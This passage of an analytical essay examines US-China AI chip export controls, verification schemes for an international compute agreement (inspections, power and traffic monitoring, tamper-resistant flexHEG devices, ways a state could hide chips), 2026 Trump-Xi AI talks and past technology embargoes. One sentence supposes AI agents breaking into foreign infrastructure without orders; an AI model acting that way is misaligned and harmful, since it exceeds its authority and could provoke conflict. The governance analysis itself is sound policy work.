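Denying China foreign chipmaking tools may also speed up the development of Chinese tools that would make the denial ineffective. Critics of the MATCH Act make this argument about machines, as Huang does about chips. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Hindustan Times. That share is smaller than the one CSIS reported, but the rise is similar. China also accounted for 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and sales like these help pay for the research that keeps foreign toolmakers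 ahead.

Lithography remains the best reason to think the delay could be long. China's first domestically built immersion machines were entering early production in mid-2026, with about five planned for that year and 20 for 2027, according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*. ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025. The Chinese machines perform less well and depend on foreign components, mostly Japanese, which leaves a chokepoint. Copying foreign machines would not remove it quickly. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) argues that even someone with a complete EUV machine would lack the supplier relationships and years of trial and error needed to reproduce it and run it competitively.

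Brown expects that China won't be able to make enough good immersion machines of its own until some time in the 2030s. As with continued sales, whether that is late enough depends on when a safety regime begins. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* contrasts a scenario in which transformative AI arrives in two or three years with one in which it takes a decade or more. Tool denial could keep Chinese production small for two or three years, but perhaps not for a decade or more.

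## The case that agreement with Beijing matters more than supply

Advocates of selling chips and advocates of withholding them both treat supply as the main way to influence Chinese AI. A third camp argues that supply could never be enough. China has nuclear weapons, and no chip embargo could force it to admit foreign inspectors or abandon a training run that it considered vital. A regime that binds China therefore needs China's consent. Once Beijing has agreed, each side needs to be able to check that the other is complying, and that depends much less on who made the chips.

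The START inspections that Barnett cites lend this some support. The United States did not supply the Soviet Union's missiles and could not cut off their production, yet Moscow accepted American inspectors in return for inspections and limits on the American side. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide system for pausing large training runs, with the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties among its models. The chemical treaty is the closer match because it puts the same basic duties on every member. The nuclear treaty requires inspections only in countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, so China, which has nuclear weapons, accepts inspections voluntarily.

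AI would be harder to inspect than missiles because the same chips can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions. Inspectors would have to count the chips and also find out what they were being used for.

### What inspectors could check

An agreement would probably begin with each government declaring its large data centres and the chips inside them, and inspectors would visit to check the list against the machines. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, proposes that an international body keep a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. Declarations, inspections and such a register do not require the chips to be American.

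A government could leave a data centre off its list, so inspectors would also want to count chips as they left the fab. This is hard because some of the chips on every wafer (the silicon disc on which a fab prints them) do not work. Suppose a Chinese fab processes 10,000 wafers a month with 60 AI chips on each, and reports that 40% of the chips work, or 240,000. If the true figure were 45%, it could hide another 30,000 every month, which is within Barnett's range of 10,000 to 100,000 processors for training a leading model. Inspectors would therefore need to count working chips at the testing and packaging stage, and could check the total against deliveries of high-bandwidth memory.

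While China still imports lithography machines, foreign suppliers could help inspectors, since their sales records show roughly how many machines the country has. If China made its own, inspectors would have to rely on Chinese records or visit the toolmakers too. Supply therefore affects how easily governments can verify an agreement, even if it can't force anyone to sign one.

One way to look for undeclared sites is to track electricity use. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need about 7 megawatts and 100,000 need about 70, before cooling and other equipment. The smaller site could pass for an ordinary factory, but the larger one would be hard to disguise. At a declared site, a power meter could show that the chips were in heavy use, but not what computations they were running.

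Network traffic can indicate whether chips are training a model or answering users' questions. Thousands of chips training one model must constantly exchange results, whereas chips answering questions can work in small groups. Inspectors could measure the traffic between groups of chips without reading the data. An agreement could also cap the speed of the connections between groups. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose fixed groupings of chips, among other mechanisms. Training methods that need less communication would make both the measurements and the cap less effective.

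Limits on training would also need regular revision as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower the threshold when a model matches the previous best performance with less compute. In an agreement between rivals, each reduction might need new consent from both Beijing and Washington.

Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to look for secret sites and report them, as they do for nuclear weapons programmes. They accept that small amounts of compute would escape any such system, but think it could still cover the most powerful models.

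### A device that rivals could both trust

Inspectors who watched only power and traffic would have to infer what a chip was computing. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposal to have the hardware itself provide the evidence. A separate security chip, the guarantee processor, would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure and let others verify what the AI chip had done or would do. It might certify that the AI chip had not been used in a training run above an agreed size, or block such a run. The parties could update the rules later, and in one version of the proposal a group of approvers would have to agree to each update.

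China would have little reason to trust such a device if an American company designed it alone, because the designer could hide a way to spy on Chinese chips or disable them. The fear is reasonable. Aarne and Petrie point to speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two US encryption standards. They describe several ways to make a design that both sides could accept:

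- **Review an existing design.** Experts from both sides could examine the plans for a security chip, preferably an open-source one such as OpenTitan, and ask for a justification of every choice. This suits software and chip logic, which reviewers can check mathematically, better than physical defences.
- **Design a new one together.** Each side would see every decision as the other made it, which would make a hidden weakness harder to slip in. Aarne and Petrie think the enclosure may need this approach.
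- **Use two processors.** Each side would make one to the same specification, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. The enclosure could also have two layers, one from each side. Aarne and Petrie give an increase in security costs from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost as an example of a tolerable price.
- **Build each other's enclosures.** China would design the casing around American chips and the United States the casing around Chinese ones, so each would want to make it hard to open. This would not work for the processor, because a hidden flaw might let one side restrict the other's chips.

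Both sides would also have to trust the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, resident staff from each major bloc, and detailed tests on a random sample of finished devices. If testers sample a fraction *p* of devices and *n* of them are compromised, the chance of picking at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the testers sampled one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. If 10,000 were compromised, the low end of Barnett's range, the chance would exceed 99.9%. Sampling is therefore good protection against a secret training run that uses newly made devices, provided that the testers can recognise a compromised device. It does little to prevent the theft of a finished model, which might take only one compromised device, because the testers would have a 0.1% chance of picking that device.

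FlexHEGs were still a proposal when Aarne and Petrie wrote in April 2025. Some components existed, including commercial security modules and tamper-resistant casings, but manufacturers had mostly built them to withstand attackers less determined than a foreign intelligence service. Aarne and Petrie think governments could adopt a rough interim standard quickly but would need much longer for one that rivals could rely on. Al Ramiah and colleagues also concede that mechanisms requiring hardware changes are not ready to deploy. AI chips made without the device would remain in use for years, and inspectors would have to keep track of them. An agreement with China in the next few years would therefore have to rest mainly on declarations, visits and outside measurements.

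### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have so far discussed much more modest steps. They held an AI dialogue in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and scheduled another dialogue for November (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

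The channel is meant to stop an accident from looking like an attack. If American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure without orders, for example, Washington would need a quick way to tell Beijing that it had not sent them. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who said its usefulness would depend on whether the text defined an "incident" and who sat at each end. By mid-November the channel was not yet working, and officials still relied mostly on direct contact with one another, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

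For a channel to work, both governments would also need information to share. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an opinion article in a Slovenian newspaper, points out that no American federal law requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents. It argues that Beijing does not get the necessary information from its companies either. If so, each government would struggle to verify its own compliance, let alone the other's.

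Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described the result as an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI. Trump described it more loosely, telling NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have guardrails, at least minimal ones, but had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, which credits Reuters. The next day he told reporters that the two countries would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

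Beijing's public account was consistent with this but no more specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump and Xi seem to broadly agree that some safeguards are desirable, but neither has committed to a particular limit on AI development.

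The most specific result concerned weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. It would also be very hard to verify, since an inspector would need to see how each country's commanders make decisions.

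Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

Inspection would need Washington's consent as well as Beijing's, and Washington shows little sign of giving it. In September, Trump said that the United States was well ahead in AI and that he was "not looking to open it up", CBS News reported. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA. He is therefore unlikely to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres, and Beijing would hardly accept one-sided inspections.

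### Whether consent needs leverage

One objection to the third position is that Beijing may need a reason to consent. Inspections are intrusive and limits on training are burdensome, so Washington might have to offer something in return, most obviously access to chips or chipmaking tools. If China no longer needed either, that offer would give Beijing little reason to agree.

Washington could offer to limit its own training runs instead. Trump claimed in September that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead. If he was right, Beijing would value American restraint even if China bought no American chips. But that value would depend partly on the American lead, which export controls are meant to protect. Chan said that Trump's confidence in that lead gave him more freedom to approve AI discussions. Someone who puts agreement first might therefore still support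 some export controls.

The Shenzhen summit shows how little the United States has secured through export pressure so far. It tightened its chip restrictions on 16 November, three days before the leaders met. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Xi nevertheless gave Trump an unusually warm welcome, and that the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told the newspaper that Beijing needed to stop a spiral of further controls. Pressure may have given China a reason to stay friendly, but that is a much smaller concession than admitting inspectors. China's Commerce Ministry also threatened countermeasures that week, and Beijing has its own leverage through mineral exports.

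Pressure could also make inspections harder for Beijing to accept. Allen reported that SMIC obtained restricted American tools through other Chinese fabs. An inspector counting chips might see those machines, and Washington could use the information to close the route. Inspectors would also learn how many of a fab's chips worked, which would show American officials where their controls hurt most. As long as the United States tries to hold back the Chinese chip industry, Beijing has good reason to regard safety inspectors as spies. At the September summit, Xi urged the two countries not to spend their efforts "guarding against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026).

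Chinese chip independence might ease Beijing's fear of letting foreigners inspect or limit its chips. A country that relies on foreign chips takes a large risk by allowing this, because a dispute could leave it with restricted hardware and no replacements. If China made its own chips, it could accept a limit on training because its factories would still be running if the agreement collapsed. It would also have fewer foreign tools to hide in its fabs. Chip independence worries Western governments, but on this view it could make Beijing easier to negotiate with.

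Chip independence could equally make Beijing less interested in negotiating at all. Independence should help if China refuses inspections mainly because it fears being cut off, but if it refuses because it expects to gain more from unrestricted AI, independence would remove one of the few drawbacks of refusing. The September and November talks don't show which motive is closer to the truth, because neither government is known to have asked the other to accept inspections.

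The Soviet precedent suggests that a country that is self-sufficient in a technology can still agree to limits on it, but not that it will do so quickly. Moscow signed START in 1991, 34 years after it first tested an intercontinental missile.

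## What the H20 and H200 episodes show about cause and effect

The claim that U.S. restrictions speed up Chinese chip independence is hard to test because nobody can observe a China that was never restricted. The closest thing to a test came in 2025 and 2026, when Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, allowed them again a few months later, and then approved the much faster H200. If Chinese companies had turned to domestic chips only because they could not buy American ones, legal sales should have recovered quickly. Sales stayed small, largely because the Chinese government discouraged or blocked purchases, for reasons that are less clear.

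### The H20, banned and then refused

Nvidia made the H20 for China to comply with American export limits. Richard Windsor, an analyst cited by Mobile World Live, put its computing speed at 14% of an H100's, but its fast memory made it useful for inference. In early 2025 Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were ordering more H20s as demand for DeepSeek's cheap models grew, according to Stephen Nellis of Reuters.

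On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to a filing by Nvidia (2025), the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth, and officials were worried that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The $5.5 billion charge that Huang mentioned to Stratechery was the filing's upper estimate. The actual charge was $4.5 billion, according to quarterly results from Nvidia (2025). The company had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the roughly ten weeks before the requirement and could not ship another $2.5 billion that quarter. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter.

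The US government changed course in July. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors on the company's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that a few Chinese customers had licences by late August, but that Nvidia had shipped nothing under them. US officials expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue from licensed sales but had published no regulation requiring it. In a later filing quoted by Fortune (2025), Nvidia warned that such a payment might expose it to lawsuits.

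Kress thought Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if the political problems were resolved. It sold about $50 million worth, according to a summary of Nvidia's next earnings call.

Beijing had already told companies in August to avoid the H20, especially for government and security work, and to explain any choice of Nvidia over a domestic chip, according to The Tech Portal's *China bars domestic companies from buying Nvidia AI chips citing security risks* (2025). Officials said they suspected hidden features in the chip. Nvidia had promised Chinese customers about 700,000 H20s, and The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reported that unfinished stock was sitting at a packaging company.

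In September China's internet regulator ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing a second export-compliant chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and to cancel their orders. Customs officers then stepped up checks on Nvidia chips at major ports, according to Outlook Business' *China Tightens the Screws on Nvidia's AI Chips Import*.

Beijing went further in November 2025 and ordered all new state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* reports the order, citing Reuters, and adds that the government offered energy subsidies of up to 50% to companies that bought Chinese chips, because those chips use more electricity for the same work.

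### The H200, approved in Washington and held in Hong Kong

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 matches the H100 in computing speed, so by Windsor's estimate it is about seven times as fast as the H20. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials in Washington apparently thought that controlled sales of an older chip might slow China's drive for independence while the newer Blackwell and Rubin generations remained unavailable to China.

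The conditions in the January 2026 rule made the H200 an uncertain source of supply. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a seller could ship to China at most half as many units of a chip as it had shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia's American customers bought 2 million H200s and then moved to newer models, China could receive at most 1 million. The seller also had to certify that the exports would not delay any American order or take foundry capacity from American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples, and Chinese buyers had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely.

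Chinese officials had already started planning their own conditions. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that in December they asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted, and considered linking imports to purchases of Chinese chips. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) notes that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said China was rejecting the H200 and outfoxing American strategy.

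The two governments' rules also seem to have conflicted. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) says that Chinese customs received orders in January to block the H200 and that Beijing told companies to limit Nvidia purchases to their operations abroad. Jordamøn is a pseudonymous newsletter writer, so these claims need some caution. It is certain, however, that the American rule issued in January kept a presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' data centres outside China. If Jordamøn is right, Washington would license the chips only for use in China, while Beijing wanted companies to use them only elsewhere. According to the same article, Commerce Secretary Lutnick confirmed in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China.

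Beijing eased its restrictions a little over the summer. In July The Information reported that officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, to train models, but wanted them to use Chinese chips for inference. By early November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. About 600,000 more were stuck in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources.

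Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales in China for the quarter to 25 October, after assuming in August that it would have no revenue from data-centre processors there (Nvidia 2026). Financial Express cautions that the figure covers the whole Hopper family, so the H200's share is unknown. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would pay for 80,000 H200s.

Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced the unexplained halt to these shipments on 17 November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several reasons are possible. Huang, the most vocal advocate of selling to China, had left as chief executive the week before. Washington had issued its rule on remote use a day before the halt, and Nvidia was setting up a board committee on national security and export controls, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI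 chips to China despite US approval* reported. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University as saying that China had also largely refused to accept H200s before the halt. The halt is therefore poor evidence of what Beijing wanted, and it ended the closest thing to an experiment after only one quarter of substantial sales.

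### Three explanations for Beijing's refusal

One explanation is that Beijing learned from American bans not to rely on American supply. Jordamøn argues that Chinese planners drew this lesson from Washington's reversals, and The Washington Times argues that Chinese firms did too.

A second explanation is that Beijing always wanted to substitute Chinese chips for foreign ones in Chinese data centres, and began to restrict imports once the domestic chips were good enough. This fits FDD's account of industrial plans that predate the controls.

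The third is that Beijing was bargaining, turning down weaker chips in the hope of being offered better ones. *China’s AI Chip Industry Takes Root* argues that denying China American chips backfired, but acknowledges that China's apparent willingness to do without them may be a bluff, since its own chip production is still behind.

Only the learning explanation fully supports the premise that denying China American chips speeds up the development of its domestic stack. If substitution is the whole explanation, China would have moved away from Nvidia at about the same pace without any bans. If the bargaining explanation is right, China would return to American chips if the offer were good enough.

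| Explanation | If Washington had never restricted chips | When Washington offers a better chip after years of bans | If Washington then sold reliably for years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Companies keep buying Nvidia, and Beijing tolerates it | Beijing limits imports for fear of another ban | Imports slowly recover |
| Substitution | Beijing restricts imports once Chinese chips are good enough | Beijing admits only what Chinese suppliers cannot provide | Imports shrink as Chinese chips improve |
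| Bargaining | Beijing has no need to refuse | Beijing accepts once the chip is good enough | Imports rise and stay high |

The timing of Beijing's change of policy suggests that it learned from Washington's actions. At the start of 2025, more than two years after the first controls, Beijing let Chinese companies spend billions of dollars on H20s. It told them to stop only after Washington had banned the chip and then reversed itself. If Beijing had simply wanted to replace American chips with Chinese ones, it could have acted sooner. But Chinese companies also had a better alternative by then, because Huawei had introduced CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 of its chips and competes with Nvidia's systems but uses much more electricity. Beijing may have acted because American supply looked less reliable or because Chinese supply looked more adequate, and both changes came within a few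 months of each other.

Fear of another ban also doesn't explain why Beijing would refuse chips that were ready for delivery. A buyer who expects supplies to stop should stockpile, as Huawei did with high-bandwidth memory in 2024, since chips keep working after sales end. Leaving 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong makes more sense if Beijing was protecting the market for Chinese chipmakers. The learning explanation can explain this only with an added step: the bans convinced Beijing that it must have its own chip industry, and Beijing then kept Nvidia out so that the industry would have customers. Suspicion of hidden features might be a separate reason to refuse, but it is hard to reconcile with the decision to let leading developers train models on the H200.

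Beijing's choice of which chips to admit fits substitution best. It allowed some H200s for training, where CNA says Chinese chips have yet to match them, and wanted companies to use domestic chips for inference. The November 2025 order for state-funded data centres, which resembles the older 3-5-2 order on government purchases, follows a similar logic, because the government was paying and could accept the cost of weaker chips. If the order were a bluff, it would be an expensive one, because a data centre built around Huawei's chips and software can't be cheaply refitted for Nvidia's. Beijing also does not seem to have relaxed its push for domestic chips after Washington approved the H200, judging by the domestic quota for data centres that Perry World House reported.

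Beijing turned down the H20, and within months Washington offered the far better H200. This sequence supports the bargaining explanation. Trump may have had other reasons for the offer, including Huang's lobbying and trade talks with Xi, but a negotiator in Beijing could reasonably have concluded that refusal worked.

If Beijing wanted a better chip, though, it should have welcomed the H200. By Windsor's estimate, the 700,000 H20s that Nvidia had promised equaled about 98,000 H100s in computing speed. The H200s in Hong Kong equaled about 600,000, or six times as many. Beijing might have been holding out for Blackwell, but there is little sign that it made its import policy conditional on getting that chip. Nvidia had asked permission to sell Blackwell, but The Straits Times reports that the Trump administration never agreed.

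### What Chinese companies wanted

The best evidence that anyone in China waited for a better offer concerns companies, whose interests differed from the government's. When Nvidia launched the RTX Pro 6000D in 2025, some large buyers declined to order it because they thought it too expensive for its performance and hoped Washington would approve something better. By October 2026 those hopes had faded. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a similar card, the RTX PRO 5500, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Nvidia told partners that they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they had requested.

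Prices on the unofficial market also suggest that the bans did not persuade companies to prefer Chinese chips. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times as much as a year earlier.

In the version of the premise that CSIS describes, customers choose domestic suppliers for themselves because they fear losing access. That fits poorly with 2026, when the government had to hold customers back from buying Nvidia's chips. It doesn't refute that version, though, because computing power was so scarce that companies were buying whatever they could get. Jordamøn says that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba also placed bulk orders for Huawei's chips. Orders placed with both suppliers during a shortage don't show which one a company would choose if both had plenty to sell.

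Beijing may also have found a way to protect Chinese chipmakers without leaving AI developers short of chips. If it did steer Nvidia purchases to data centres abroad, companies could train models there while domestic data centres bought from Huawei. That would help explain why Chinese officials who were blocking the H200 also warned Washington in November against further limits on chip exports, as The Indian Express reported. The American rule of 16 November threatened this arrangement, and Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China".

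### Why the sequence cannot settle the question

The most likely explanation combines substitution and learning. Beijing had wanted a domestic chip industry for decades, and the H20 ban gave it a reason, or at least a convenient occasion, to close the market sooner. But the two episodes don't show how much sooner. They are evidence only about the middle column of the table, because Washington made both offers after years of controls. Learning and substitution both predict that Beijing would then restrict imports, so the restrictions do little to distinguish them.

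Some made-up probabilities show how little the evidence can do. Suppose someone starts out thinking that the three explanations are equally likely. They judge that Beijing would have restricted the H200 with a probability of 80% under learning, 90% under substitution and 40% under bargaining. Once Beijing does restrict it, Bayes' rule gives each explanation a new probability equal to its own figure divided by the sum of all three:

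- **Learning:** 0.8 ÷ 2.1 = 38%
- **Substitution:** 0.9 ÷ 2.1 = 43%
- **Bargaining:** 0.4 ÷ 2.1 = 19%

Bargaining loses ground, but learning and substitution stay almost level. The details of timing and rationing add something, though they point in different directions.

The offers also fell well short of the steady supply that advocates of continued sales have in mind. The H20 came with a payment to the US government that no regulation set out, and the H200 came with a tariff, a sales cap and priority for American buyers. Beijing could expect to lose access to either chip again. Its refusal is therefore weak evidence of how it would have treated an unrestricted Nvidia, or how it might treat one that could promise ten years of supply.

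Imports are also only indirect evidence about the premise, which concerns how fast China builds its own industry. American limits on chipmaking tools stayed in place throughout both episodes, so Chinese fabs could not expand freely no matter how many customers Beijing sent them. Keeping Nvidia out may have brought Huawei orders it could not fill.

The causal question matters most for bans that Washington has yet to impose. If the learning explanation is right, each new ban may reduce Washington's future leverage, even if the ban is later lifted. If Beijing was going to replace foreign technology anyway, a ban sacrifices much less leverage. The question matters less for chips that Washington has already restricted because, under either explanation, permission to sell on the terms of 2025 and 2026 did not bring back China's dependence on Nvidia.

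The RTX PRO 5500 may provide better evidence in 2027. Nvidia has told customers to expect commercial deliveries in the first quarter, and those customers want the cards mainly for inference, which Beijing has tried to reserve for Chinese chips. Beijing is likely to let the cards in if it was holding out for something better and has given up, but to keep most of them out if it is committed to replacing foreign chips, unless Chinese chipmakers still can't meet the demand.

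## What earlier technology denials produced

The H20 and H200 episodes lasted less than two years, too short a time to show whether denial leads to lasting independence, but older denials can be traced over decades. Governments have refused rivals, and sometimes allies, the means to build atomic bombs, rocket engines, supercomputers and jet engines. Some of the countries refused had their own version within six years, while others still buy from abroad after forty.

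The table compares seven cases. It leaves out the best-known precedent, the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, because that covered thousands of products. Reliable cost figures are rare, since most of the programmes were secret or had state funding.

| Case | What the supplier withheld | Time to an independent version | How close it came | Supplier's later influence or visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
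| Britain's atomic bomb | US nuclear information, from 1946 | 6 years | Worked, but the US tested a hydrogen bomb a month later | US regained influence from 1958 |
| China's atomic bomb | A Soviet prototype and advisers, from 1959–60 | 5 years | Worked; hydrogen bomb followed in 1967 | Moscow lost its influence |
| India's cryogenic rocket engine | Russian know-how, under US pressure, from 1993 | About 20 years | Similar to a 1960s Russian design | US lost little |
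| Commercial satellites | US satellites and parts, from 1999 | 6 years, from a European supplier | Competitive | US lost sales and some control over launches |
| China's space station | Cooperation with NASA, by law from 2011 | 11 years, but planned since 1992 | About a sixth of the International Space Station's mass | China chooses its own partners |
| Chinese supercomputers | Intel processors, from 2014–15 | About 3 years | Slightly slower than the planned Intel version | US lost sight of the fastest machines for several years |
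| Jet engines | Western manufacturing know-how, for decades | Over 20 years for fighters; airliners still used Western engines in 2023 | Behind | US and Europe kept much of theirs |

### The 2015 ban on Intel processors

The supercomputer case is the closest to today's AI chip controls. In 2013 Tianhe-2, a supercomputer in Guangzhou, ranked first on the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest. It got most of its speed from Intel's Xeon Phi processors, and its builder, China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), planned to upgrade to a newer model. According to an Intel statement quoted by WikiChip, the US Commerce Department told Intel in August 2014 that it needed a licence to ship the processors, then refused to grant one.

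In February 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* extended licence requirements to all exports to NUDT and three national supercomputing centres of items covered by US export rules. It cited a belief that Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine supported work on nuclear explosives.

Sixteen months later another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place with 93 petaflops (93 quadrillion operations a second), nearly three times Tianhe-2's score. It ran on Chinese processors, but Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, thought the ban probably had no effect on its schedule, because its builders had already chosen the Chinese ShenWei processor. An older version of that processor had powered another machine since 2011. Feldman did think the ban led to a more concerted Chinese effort to make such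 chips.

Tianhe-2 is a better test because it lost chips that its owners were waiting for. They had hoped to pass 100 petaflops in 2016, according to TOP500's *China Will Deploy Exascale Prototype This Year*. Instead, NUDT developed its own processor, the Matrix-2000. Feldman (2017), in *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops*, put its speed at about 2.5 trillion operations a second, compared with about 3 trillion for the Intel chip NUDT had wanted. The upgraded machine came fourth in the June 2018 ranking. The ban therefore seems to have delayed NUDT by one or two years and left the machine at least 5% slower than planned.

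Even that result overstates what NUDT achieved in response to the ban. WikiChip notes that NUDT was already planning the Matrix-2000, its substitute for the one part Washington withheld, before the ban. The upgraded machine also kept its Intel host processors.

TaihuLight was also weaker than its TOP500 ranking suggested. That ranking is based on Linpack, which mainly measures arithmetic speed. Another test, HPCG, depends more on how quickly memory and connections deliver data. In the 2016 HPCG rankings, TaihuLight scored 0.37 petaflops, while the older, Intel-based Tianhe-2 scored 0.58.

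TaihuLight still impressed the American specialists, about 60 of them, who met in September 2016 at the request of the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy. Their report, NSA-DOE's *U.S. Leadership in High Performance Computing (HPC)* (2016), described the machine as homegrown and useful for real research. Many of the specialists thought China could be ahead of the United States by 2020. They complained that export controls on supercomputer parts hurt American companies and "do little to retard the development of foreign competition".

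Some of these specialists worked for laboratories and companies that would benefit from the surge in public funding they recommended. An American supercomputer retook first place in June 2018. TaihuLight was also only partly "homegrown", because China made its chips on a 28-nanometre process when Chinese fabs relied on imported lithography machines. The 2015 ban covered processors for a few customers but did not cover those machines.

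### How the United States lost sight of Chinese supercomputers

Washington went further in April 2021. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021) named the national centres in Wuxi and Shenzhen and a company behind the Sunway machines, among others. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) adopted a presumption of refusal for licence applications, whereas in 2015 it had promised to review each one on its merits.

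Around then, China's fastest machines stopped appearing in the TOP500, though sources disagree on the date. Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500* (2026) says China had submitted no Linpack result since 2019. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* puts the halt around 2021, and Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) puts it in 2023. The 2023 date looks too late, because a Chinese scientist said in 2022 that submissions had "halted indefinitely" over trade friction with the United States, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*.

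Outsiders could still learn about some of China's supercomputers. Two machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, appeared in research papers competing for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for scientific computing. Data Center Dynamics' *China publishes list of its most powerful supercomputers* gives outside estimates of about 1.05 and 1.3 exaflops of sustained speed (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops). By those estimates, either was more than ten times as fast as TaihuLight, yet China's own national ranking left both out. Ling's *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries* reports that Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, thought there might be a third such machine.

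This matters for compute governance because a regulator has to know roughly how much compute exists. In 2016 the NSA-DOE specialists warned that the United States could make serious planning mistakes if it overestimated or underestimated Chinese supercomputing. While NUDT bought from Intel, American officials could learn much from sales records and licence applications. Once China used its own processors and published no results, the officials had to rely on scientific papers, conversations at conferences and presumably intelligence.

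Chip independence alone did not end disclosure, though, because China had published TaihuLight's design and test results in detail. Fear of sanctions seems to have mattered more. Dongarra has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit results, and Tom's Hardware attributes the omissions to a desire to avoid American attention.

China returned to the ranking in June 2026 with LineShine, which took first place at 2.198 exaflops, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The machine is in the Shenzhen centre that Washington put on the Entity List five years earlier. Tom's Hardware suggests disclosure had become safer because Washington could no longer cut off any Western parts. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that China hoped to persuade the world that export controls were useless. Both explanations could be true,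 and the first gives some support to the idea that independence can make Beijing less secretive.

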